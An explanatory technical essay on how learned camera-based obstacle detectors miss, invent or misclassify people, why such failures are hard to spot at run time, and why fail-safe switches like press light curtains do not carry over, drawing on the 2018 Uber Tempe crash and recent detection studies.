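# Why failures of visual obstacle detection are hard to identify, and why a conventional fail-safe switch does not solve them

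## How a learned obstacle detector works and what a fail-safe switch needs

An obstacle detector is a learned model that takes sensor data, mainly camera images, and returns a list of objects, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score. Cars, delivery robots, drones, trains and factory robots increasingly rely on these detectors to find people and things in their way. Most are neural networks, which learn to detect objects from labelled example images rather than from rules written by a programmer.

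A fail-safe switch puts a machine into a state known in advance to be safe when it registers a fault. Engineers used these switches long before neural networks, and on a factory floor they usually work by cutting the power. There are several problems with using one to turn off a camera-guided machine, or change it over to a simpler system, whenever its obstacle detector fails. Understanding these problems requires some knowledge of both the detector and the switch.

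### From camera frame to brakes

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 3 metres to the side of the car's path. The car's camera takes ten images a second, the rate in an example from Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan's *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (2023), so the car travels about 1.4 metres between images.

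The detector first cleans up each image, for example by removing noise. The network then turns the pixel values into candidate boxes, rectangles that may contain an object, with a score for each class. An image can produce thousands of boxes, and most are wrong or duplicates. The detector therefore discards every box whose confidence score is below a threshold, such as 0.5. Then, where boxes overlap heavily, non-max suppression keeps only the one with the highest score. The remaining boxes are the detector's output for that frame.

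The confidence score ranks candidate boxes, but it is not necessarily the probability that a box is correct. A detector can score a thousand boxes at 0.9 and be right about far fewer than nine hundred of them. The developers choose a threshold, and the detector discards boxes that score below it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed objects but increases false detections. If the van hides the pedestrian's legs and the best box around her scores 0.45, a higher threshold removes it, and the rest of the car receives the same list as it would for an empty street. A threshold of 0.4 would have kept her on the list, probably along with a few more signposts and shadows labelled as people.

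A single list gives the positions of objects but not their motion. To estimate motion, the car needs a tracker, a program that keeps a record, or track, of each object over time. At every new frame, the tracker estimates where each tracked object should be, pairs the new boxes with the old tracks by closeness or overlap, and updates each object's speed and direction. Trackers commonly wait for a few detections in a row before they confirm a new track, because a box that appears once and vanishes is often an error. If a tracker waits for three detections in a row, the car travels almost 3 metres between the first and the third.

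The car's software uses the track to predict the pedestrian's path and compares it with the car's planned path. Walking at 1.6 metres a second, she reaches the car's path in just under 1.9 seconds, while the car, at 50 km/h, travels 26 metres. Braking from that speed on a dry road takes roughly 14 metres. If the two are on course to meet, the software has about 12 metres, or 0.9 seconds (about nine frames), to detect her, track her and decide to brake.

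The car's correct response depends on the obstacle's class as well as its position. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an emergency braking system that has to stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser scanner can measure the distance to an obstacle and compare it with the braking distance, which may be enough for a robot platform in a factory. Cars need a learned detector mainly because a laser scanner cannot tell a person from a van, and a car that stopped for every object the scanner detected would hardly move.

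### How developers score a detector

Developers test a detector by running it on images in which people have already drawn a box around every object, then comparing the two sets of boxes. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union, which is the area that both boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the labelled box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so their intersection over union is 0.6. That counts as a match under the common rule of 0.5 or more, but as an error under a stricter rule of 0.75.

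Once the boxes are paired, what remains unpaired is the errors. A labelled person with no matching box is a missed detection, also known as a false negative. A reported person with no matching label is a false detection, or false positive. Two ratios summarise the count:

- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections that the model reported
- recall = correct detections ÷ all objects that the labels contain

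If an image set contains ten people and the detector reports nine boxes, eight of which match, its precision is 8/9 and its recall is 8/10. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. For safety, recall on people matters most, because the machine may hit a person the detector misses. Precision also matters, because users may be tempted to disable the protection if the machine keeps stopping when no one is there.

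*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) reports full test results for a safety function of this kind. Cameras watch the area around a robot arm, which must stop when a person comes near but keep moving when a driverless transport vehicle does. On a test set of 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people, the detector missed 1,897 of them, a recall of about 0.75. The team had filled the set with hard cases, including people behind boxes and people covered from head to foot, so the result does not show how often the detector would miss someone on an ordinary shift.

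They aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and propose combining frames to achieve it. If the chance of missing a person in one frame is 0.2518, the chance of missing the same person in nine consecutive frames is 0.2518 to the ninth power, or about four in a million. As they point out, this works only if the misses are statistically independent, and their own examples suggest they are not. A worker who crouches to tie a shoe, for instance, is in the same awkward pose in all nine frames. The calculation also compares a chance per nine frames with a limit per hour. At ten frames a second, an hour with someone always in view contains 4,000 separate runs of nine frames, and four in a million for each run comes to more than one failure in a hundred hours. Waiting for nine frames also takes time, and on the street described above it would use up nearly the whole margin for braking.

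Benchmarks often summarize a detector's performance as a single number, mean average precision, which averages precision over the range of recall and then over the classes. It is useful for comparing models but is poor evidence of safety, because a model can have a high average and still fail systematically in particular situations, as Kurzidem and colleagues warn.

Any such score holds only for conditions like those in the test images. Developers therefore state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of place, weather, light, speed and traffic for which they designed the system. The factory team's ODD, for instance, covers people walking at up to 1.6 metres a second, so a worker who runs is outside it. Cheng and colleagues note that the written ODD of a complex system is often incomplete, and that part of it is only implicit in the images the developers happened to collect.

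### A switch that works: the light curtain

A mechanical power press stamps parts between two dies, and an operator may feed it by hand. A light curtain is one way to protect the operator's hand. *Light curtains* (2010), a leaflet from the International Social Security Association (ISSA), describes a transmitter on one side, a receiver on the other, and a detection zone of parallel beams between them. The curtain must detect an object 20 millimetres thick to protect a hand, or 14 millimetres thick to protect a finger.

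While light arrives on every beam, the receiver keeps an output switched on, and the press can run. When a hand interrupts a beam, the output switches off, the clutch disconnects the moving slide from the drive, and a brake stops the slide. Under the US workplace rule in eCFR's *Mechanical power presses*, the brake must engage by itself and need outside power to stay released, so a power cut also stops the press. The curtain's distance from the dies must be greater than a hand speed of 63 inches a second multiplied by the time the press takes to stop. A press that stops in 0.2 seconds therefore needs more than 12.6 inches, about 32 centimetres. Where operators put their hands between the dies, a separate monitor must check the brake on every stroke and block the next stroke if the press has become too slow to stop for that distance.

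The remaining faults are in the curtain itself. A dead transmitter or a cut cable does no harm, since the receiver goes dark and the press stops. The dangerous fault is an output that sticks in the "on" position. Under the US rule, an internal failure must not prevent the normal stop, and it must block the next stroke until someone has repaired the device. The device must also indicate the failure.

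Designers meet demands like these with self-tests and duplicate circuits. The international standard for such equipment, IEC 61496, distinguishes a Type 2 curtain, which tests itself at intervals, from a Type 4 curtain. According to the manufacturer ABB, a Type 2 device can malfunction unnoticed between tests, whereas a fault in a Type 4 device must leave the protection intact and be noticeable because the outputs switch off at once or do not switch back on. DGUV's *Relationship between the type of an ESPE and the SIL/PL* (2015), a note from the German accident insurers, matches Type 2 to Performance Level c and Type 4 to level e, on a reliability scale from a (lowest) to e. On single frames, the robot-arm detector missed its target of level b, one level below the Type 2 curtain. The comparison is a little unfair because the levels were developed for failing hardware, and the detector missed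 its target with its hardware working.

Light curtains have blind spots too. In a letter about one press, the US workplace regulator OSHA (1998) told a company that a curtain would not satisfy the rule if employees could walk into the press bed while the machine was operational. A person who has passed through the beams no longer interrupts them. However, an engineer can find this gap with a tape measure before anyone switches the press on, and close it with a fence or with a lock that prevents a restart.

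### Three conditions

The press stops safely because three things are true of it:

1. The device can recognise the fault.
2. The designers know a safe state in advance.
3. The machine can reach that state without the part that failed.

The sections that follow test a learned detector against each of these conditions. In the press, all three are the result of deliberate design.

Faults in the press's optics are easy to recognise because the press runs only while light reaches the receiver. Nearly all of them interrupt the light, as a hand would, and so stop the press. A self-test can find the others by switching the beam off and checking that the receiver goes dark. Cameras can work on this principle too. IEC 61496 has a part for vision-based devices that monitor a fixed reference pattern and stop the machine when something hides it. With a learned detector, by contrast, the car may continue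 when the list of detections contains nobody in its path, and a missed detection also produces such a list. More elaborate systems try to recognise faults with a run-time monitor, a component that checks the system while it works, but the monitor still needs some sign that distinguishes a fault from normal operation.

Not every machine has a known safe state. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association, states that fail-safe operation is impossible without a safe switched-off state. Even in a factory, cutting the power can be unsafe. A powered clamp holding a heavy tool drops it when the power fails, and ZVEI rules out switching off in such cases.

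For automated road vehicles, the nearest equivalent to the press at rest is what SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls the minimal risk condition. This is the stable, stopped condition to which the driver or the driving system brings a vehicle that cannot or should not complete its trip. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) restates the purpose as reducing the risk of a crash, which is a weaker guarantee of safety than a stopped press provides.

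The press reaches its safe state with a brake that needs neither the light curtain nor the power supply. The US rule forbids light curtains on presses with a full-revolution clutch, which cannot disengage until the crankshaft has completed its turn. The dies on such a press would close even if the curtain detected the hand. The software counterpart to the independent brake is the Simplex architecture, which hands control from a complex program to a simple, trusted one. A car whose detector has failed can still brake without the camera, but steering to the side of the road requires detecting what is standing there.

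## How detectors miss, invent and misidentify people

Unlike a light curtain, which has one dangerous fault that its makers can test for, an obstacle detector and its tracker can fail in at least five ways. They can miss a person, report one who is not there, misclassify a real person, lose her track or confuse it with another, or put her in the wrong place. The car's response and the remedy both depend on the type of failure.

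### Five failures and their effects

When a detector misses a pedestrian, the car drives on as if the road were empty. How much this matters depends largely on how far away the pedestrian is. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) sorted the people in a standard set of street images by distance and visibility. Their "foreground" contains everyone who is clearly visible and within 22 metres, the distance a car at 30 km/h needs for an emergency stop on a slippery road. That distance is made up of 12 metres of braking, 4 metres for 0.4 seconds of processing, and 6 metres of allowances. In work dating from 2022, they trained 44 detectors and averaged the miss rates over nine threshold settings. The detectors missed roughly 4 to 5% of the people in the foreground and 9 to 12% of clearly visible people farther away.

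A false detection can make the car brake or swerve unnecessarily. A box of the wrong size around a real pedestrian does little harm, but a box with nobody near it, which Feifel and colleagues call a ghost detection, can stop the car on an open road. Their results also show that lowering the detection threshold to avoid misses leads to frequent ghosts. At the setting that minimised misses in the foreground, even the best detector on this measure reported 0.48 ghosts per image, or almost five per second at ten images a second. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed someone in the foreground even at a threshold of 0.01.

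A system can reduce warnings about phantom objects by waiting for repeated detections, as a tracker does before it confirms a track. The collision warning in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) sounds only after the software has found an object on a collision course in several consecutive frames. It then keeps sounding through short gaps in detection.

Assigning a person to the wrong class changes how the software predicts she will move. It may predict that a pedestrian crossing the road will travel along the lane if it labels her as a vehicle, or stay where she is if it labels her as an unknown object. This error is a false association, in which the sensors register a real person but the software attaches her to the wrong class or track. A benchmark that scores each class separately counts a pedestrian labelled as a vehicle as two errors, a missed pedestrian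 and a false vehicle. In traffic, a false association can be less serious than a miss because the software has still registered something to avoid, but only if the predicted path is roughly right.

Tracks go wrong when the tracker pairs a new box with the wrong old one. Two people who pass close to each other may swap tracks, so each is assigned the other's speed and direction. The tracker may also split one object into two. In the collision-warning experiments, noisy depth estimates from real camera images led to wrong positions and swapped objects. A new track has no past positions from which to calculate a speed, so a pedestrian halfway across the road may appear to be standing still.

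Finally, the detector may report the right person in the wrong place, for example beside the car's path when she is on it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) quotes as an example a published requirement that a system locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. Even much smaller errors can spoil an estimate of speed. At ten frames a second, a 10-centimetre shift in reported position between frames looks like movement at 1 metre a second, more than half of a brisk walking pace. Trackers smooth out random jitter, but smoothing does not help much if the errors drift in one direction. Salay and colleagues describe a car that is waiting to turn left across traffic. Repeated errors in an oncoming vehicle's position lead to a wrong estimate of its speed, and the car turns in front of it.

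### Where the errors come from

Detectors make some errors without any special cause, even on test images from the same source as their training images. At the time of Ferreira and colleagues' survey, the leading detector on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, had a mean average precision of about 63%. Training images also cover only a small part of what can happen on a road, so rare situations are likely to produce more errors than common ones.

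Detectors also make errors when an object belongs to none of the classes they were trained to recognize. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a system trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with no label for dogs. Even with a better camera, the system could only label the dog as something else or treat it as background.

Weather and light can change how the same object looks to a camera. In March 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, stepped up an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-only driver-assistance system. It had opened the case in October 2024 after a Tesla using the system struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The regulator is looking at nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne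 dust. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the system either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or alerted the driver only just before the crash. In some cases it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla later updated the function meant to recognise poor visibility, but the company's analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

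Faults in the sensor itself, such as dead or displaced pixels and electronic noise, can have a similar effect on the image. These errors are the closest to a fault in a light curtain, and engineers can handle them in familiar ways, by testing for the defect, adjusting the sensor or switching to a spare.

A detector may fail on people or objects with an unusual appearance. One trained on summer images may fail on people in winter coats, and one that can detect upright trucks may fail on a truck lying on its side. Ferreira and colleagues separate such cases from bad weather because the image is clear. Removing noise therefore doesn't help, and neither does a spare camera, which would capture the same unusual appearance. They suggest looking for features that stay constant, such as faces, though a face may not be visible when a pedestrian is looking away.

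An attacker can also change an object so that the model misreads it with high confidence. For instance, the model can mistake black lines painted on a road for a lane marking. General-purpose safeguards are likely to fail against such attacks because the attacker can design the change to get past them.

After a real crash, it is often hard to tell which cause made the detector fail, because several can be present at once. At least three are present when a person in a dark coat is half hidden by a parked car on a wet night.

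### Which people detectors miss

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent measurements. It tested eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities. The images contained 194,909 pedestrians, and other researchers had already marked the position and visibility of their joints. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed an average of 22.5% of the pedestrians. The table shows how much higher the miss rate was for some people than for others.

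| Comparison | Rise in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden, against visible | 21.1 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden, against visible | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden, against visible | 4.7 |
| Legs straight and together, against apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Arms fairly straight, against sharply bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side, against from behind | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side, against from the front | 3.0 |

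Several of these are a problem for cars. A person crossing the road is side-on to the car, and a person with her legs together is often standing at the kerb, about to cross. A parked car hides a person's legs but not her head and shoulders, which makes her much harder to detect than if only her legs were visible. The figures for single joints cannot be added together, because whatever hides an ankle usually hides the knee as well, so part of the effect of a hidden ankle comes from the rest of the leg being hidden.

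The detectors also varied widely around this average. The best of the eight missed 5.6% of pedestrians at this threshold and the worst missed 41.9%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 increased every detector's miss rate, but by very different amounts. The best detector's rate rose to 10.8%, while that of YOLOv12-X, a recent general-purpose model, rose from 18.9% to 51.3%. The better detectors also tended to detect different groups of people more equally. To check that size alone did not explain the differences between poses, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, who are mostly closer to the car, and found that every difference remained in the same direction.

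How much of a person is visible seems to affect detection most. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. The partly or largely hidden people were on average about 17 metres away, so close that a car at town speed would have to react at once. The older detectors that Feifel and colleagues list had average miss rates of 33 to 53% for people less than 65% visible, compared with 9 to 11% for the easier group that benchmarks normally report. That group leaves out many hidden people, sometimes including a person directly in front of the car.

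In crowds, people who stand close together produce overlapping boxes, and non-max suppression may remove one person's box as a duplicate. The network can also fail to separate people before this step. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) maps where a standard detector responds to an image, and in crowds the responses to neighbouring people tend to merge into one blob. People at the edge of the image or behind an obstacle produce a weak response or none.

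Differences between groups of people are smaller but consistent enough to worry about. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, and precision for people with darker skin was 2.8% lower in poor light.

The best evidence on darkness comes from tests of whole cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found that automatic emergency braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) notes that the effect is negligible on dark roads, and that most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, conducted for the institute, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a dummy crossing the track. They varied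 the dummy's clothing and the lighting, from no road lighting up to 20 lux, the level that US guidance recommends for a crossing. Two of the three cars hit the dummy on most runs, according to Safety+Health. The IIHS warned that high-visibility clothing may hide people from some of these systems.

Newer cars do better. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that in tests by AAA, the American motoring club, cars avoided a pedestrian dummy in 60% of night-time runs in 2025, up from none in 2019. High-visibility clothing had mixed effects in these tests too, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The tests cover the whole system, from sensor to brakes, so a collision does not prove that the detector missed the dummy. The software may have detected it but waited too long to brake.

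In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) proposes testing detectors separately on images with low light, glare, motion blur, crowds, small or distant people, and people behind vehicles. Developers can measure most of these conditions from the image, for instance by counting dark pixels, so they can sort existing test images without relabelling them by hand.

### Runs of misses

A single missed detection is usually harmless, because the tracker keeps a confirmed track for a while without new detections. A longer run of misses is dangerous because the tracker eventually drops the track. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) gives the example of a tracker that loses an object after nine consecutive missed detections.

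Suppose that a detector misses a particular pedestrian in one frame out of ten. This number and the next are illustrative and do not come from any test. If each miss is independent of the last, the chance of missing her in nine given frames in a row is

0.1^9 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion.

Now suppose that the misses come in runs, as they would for the factory worker who crouches to tie a shoe. If each miss is followed by another with a probability of 0.9, the chance is

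0.1 × 0.9^8 ≈ 0.043, or about 4%.

This is about 43 million times higher, yet both detectors can have a recall of exactly 0.9, so a test on separate images could not distinguish them. The only difference is that the second detector's misses come in runs that last ten frames on average, with long stretches of good detection between them. If the pedestrian stayed in view the whole time and the camera took ten frames a second, the tracker would lose her about once in three and a half years with the first detector and about once every 23 seconds with the second.

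Real detectors presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, depending on what causes the misses. Random noise in the image changes from frame to frame, while a coat, a parked van or a low sun does not. Salay and colleagues, from whom Salvi and colleagues took the nine-frame tracker, faced this problem in their own calculation. They considered a car approaching a stopped car at 40 km/h, with a detector that uses a laser scanner at ten frames a second. The tracker loses the stopped car after nine misses, and another five frames without braking make a crash unavoidable, for a total of 14 misses.

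In one study, researchers measured a miss rate of 5.2% per frame in ordinary scenes and raised it to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. Assuming that misses in different frames are independent, they calculated a chance of about one in 87,000 that the detector would miss a stopped car in 14 or more of the 55 frames of the approach. For crowded scenes, they had only 67 test frames, and the much larger allowance for error raised the chance to about one in 500. They consider independence reasonable for typical cars. But they write that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in all the following frames too, in which case the calculation does not hold.

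A better test would measure runs of consecutive misses. *Following the Flow* (2026) does this for small objects filmed with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images. For each object, it reports the longest run as a share of the time the object was present. The same measure would distinguish the two imaginary pedestrian detectors, but it requires labelled video, which takes far more work to produce than labelled single images.

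### The Tempe crash of 2018

In the best-documented failure of this kind, the car detected the person before hitting her. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at about 72 km/h. It struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

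The car, a modified Volvo XC90, carried a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software combined their data and classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its class. An object labelled as a vehicle, for example, normally received the goal of following its lane.

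Three features of this design mattered in the crash:

- Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its previous positions and treated it as new.
- An object in the "other" class had no goal, and the software assumed that it would stay where it was.
- Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal of crossing the road. The software could still predict a crossing from their observed movement, but only if it went on classifying them as pedestrians.

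The NTSB's timeline shows how these factors combined. Its object classifications come from radar and lidar. The woman becomes visible in the car's forward camera recording only about two seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | The car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
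| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | No room to steer around her; suppression of braking begins |
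| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel, at 63 km/h |

The sensors had registered the woman for more than five seconds, and for most of that time she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Her successive positions would have shown this, but the software discarded them each time it changed her class, so it kept starting again with an object that had no known speed. When a class lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software used the goal assigned to that class and predicted that she would move along the left lane, as traffic would. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The car slowed before the impact only because its planned route included a right turn.

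The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The human operator could take over during this second, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. Uber said it added the delay because it was worried that false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres for no reason.

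After the second had passed, the software was to brake hard only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car was to sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The limit on changes in braking, 5 metres per second cubed, also meant that the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. That was longer than the time left when the software first recognised the emergency.

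Avoiding the crash therefore depended on the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed four contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

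It also criticised Uber for disabling the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Uber did this because the car's radars used the same frequencies as its own, and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

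Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the software did what its designers had specified. The situation was not new to Uber. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions, which their training covered.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when the object's class changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing the road at any point. It had also removed the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could change to 20 metres per second cubed, which cut the build-up time from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. After moving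 its own radars to another frequency, Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on. Each car again carried two operators, as it had until late 2017, and a camera checked that the operator in the driver's seat was watching the road.

Uber ran the crash again in simulation with software from September 2018. This version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of 88 metres, and braked in time. Uber also reported that false alarms did not increase without the suppression, but only at speeds up to 25 mph. The car in Tempe had been travelling at almost twice that speed, where false alarms and late reactions are both more dangerous.

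## Why a wrong detection is hard to recognise while the system runs

The NTSB could reconstruct the errors in Tempe because, after the crash, it could compare the software's record of the woman with where she had been. A car on the road cannot make this comparison because it has only the output of its sensors and detectors, any of which may be wrong.

### No right answer to compare with

A monitor on a steam boiler can read the pressure and compare it with the permitted maximum. To check an obstacle detector in the same way, a monitor would need the ground truth, such as whether there is a person in the road, which Cheng and colleagues point out is unavailable at run time. Developers can test a detector on labelled images, but the images it processes while the car is driving have no labels.

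A monitor therefore has to look for errors indirectly. Cheng and colleagues list four ways to do this: compare the detector's output with that of another sensor, check it against known facts such as the laws of motion, compare it with earlier frames, or look for unusual activity inside the network. A computer can carry out each of these checks, but passing one does not prove that the detector is right, since two sensors can agree and both be wrong.

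A missed detection leaves very little for these checks to detect. If the detector misses the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van, it outputs the same list of objects as it would for an empty road. The list arrives on time and in the right format, and no component has broken. Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, describe detectors that miss pedestrians and workers "without emitting any warning". A false detection at least produces a box, which the next frame or another sensor may contradict.

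When ground truth is missing, engineers often turn the safety goal into a rule about things they can measure. A factory robot, for example, can compare its laser's distance reading with its braking distance. A camera measures pixel values, about six million of them in a full high-definition colour image, and no specification states which combinations amount to a person. A simple rule such as "a head above two legs" misses a crouching worker or someone standing behind a parked car. Ferreira and colleagues warn that rules on raw sensor data may be too conservative to use or impossible to run. Developers use a learned detector because they could not write such a rule, so they cannot give the monitor one either.

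Engineers can still write rules to check the detector's output. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, cite a rule that if the detector classifies an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, that probability should stay above 0.6 for the next five frames. Such a rule might have caught the changing labels in Tempe. But it applies only after the detector has found the cyclist, so it doesn't help when the detector never detects a person at all.

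### A miss may have no score

When the system misses a person, there may be no low confidence score to serve as a warning. Each score belongs to a candidate box, and the network may not have formed a box around the person. If it did, the threshold may have removed the box and its score. A monitor could look through the discarded boxes, but most of them contain nothing.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested how well confidence alone reveals a miss, using a lidar detector and 6,019 frames of street scenes. In about 15% of the frames, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. The test treated a frame as suspicious if the highest confidence score in it was low.

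The confidence score did worse than guessing at identifying frames with a miss. Such tests are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen frame with a miss as more suspicious than a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the confidence score gave 0.436. At the threshold the team had tuned on other data, the test flagged 98% of the frames with a miss and 99% of the frames without one. The team's likely explanation is that misses tend to happen in busy scenes, which also contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores. For example, a detector can give a bus a high score and miss the pedestrian next to it.

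Low scores are especially hard to interpret in detection transformers, a newer family of detectors that always output a fixed number of candidate boxes, usually several hundred. Training matches one box to each real object and penalises the remaining, spare boxes unless the model classes them as "background". *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) found that spare boxes often sit accurately on a real object even though their scores are close to zero. A low score for "person" may therefore reflect doubt, for example about a figure on a billboard, or it may belong to a spare box on a clear pedestrian, and nothing in the output distinguishes the two. The clear pedestrian normally also has a main box with a high score, so the spare box does no harm as long as the software keeps the main one.

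Their analysis also shows why even ideal training does not turn these scores into probabilities. Suppose that a box has a probability P of being the one that training matches to a real object. The score that minimises the training penalty is

score = P ÷ (P + w × (1 − P)),

where w is the reduced weight that training gives to errors on background, for example 0.1. If P is 0.1, the best score is 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.53. A box with one chance in ten would pass a threshold of 0.5.

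### How far scores differ from accuracy

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of the detections with a score of 0.8, for instance, about 80% should be correct, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. To measure this, researchers sort detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the bin's precision:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of all detections) × |average score − precision|

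Suppose 60% of detections have an average score of 0.9 but only 75% of them are right, and the other 40% have an average score of 0.4 and 35% of them are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured this for a camera detector and a lidar detector, on ordinary street scenes and on the same scenes with ten kinds of artificial corruption. They also tested corrections that convert raw scores into more realistic ones. The standard correction in the table learns the conversion from labelled examples, separately for each class. Their own version also accounts for how unfamiliar each detected object is to the network.

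| Calibration error | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Standard correction | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Correction with unfamiliarity | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Correction helps, even on corrupted data. But the lidar detector's corrected error almost quadruples when conditions change, and the car has no labels to detect the increase. Combining the results of six separately trained copies of the network, a common way to estimate uncertainty, did not improve on the raw scores. A change of city had a milder effect. When the correction was fitted in Boston and tested in Singapore, the camera detector's error was 5.1%, or 3.6% with the unfamiliarity adjustment, compared with 10.1% for raw scores.

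Scores can be much further off when the input is unlike anything the network was trained to recognise. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then showed one 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as a digit with a probability of at least 0.95. The last step in such a network converts its outputs into probabilities that add up to 1 across the ten digits, so it classifies even a shirt as a digit. Obstacle detectors usually have a way to reject background, but they can make a similar error. In an experiment in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a network classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence.

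Calibration also depends on the detector's design. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), small single-step detectors kept the most consistent calibration across weather conditions, and the detection transformer had the largest mismatch.

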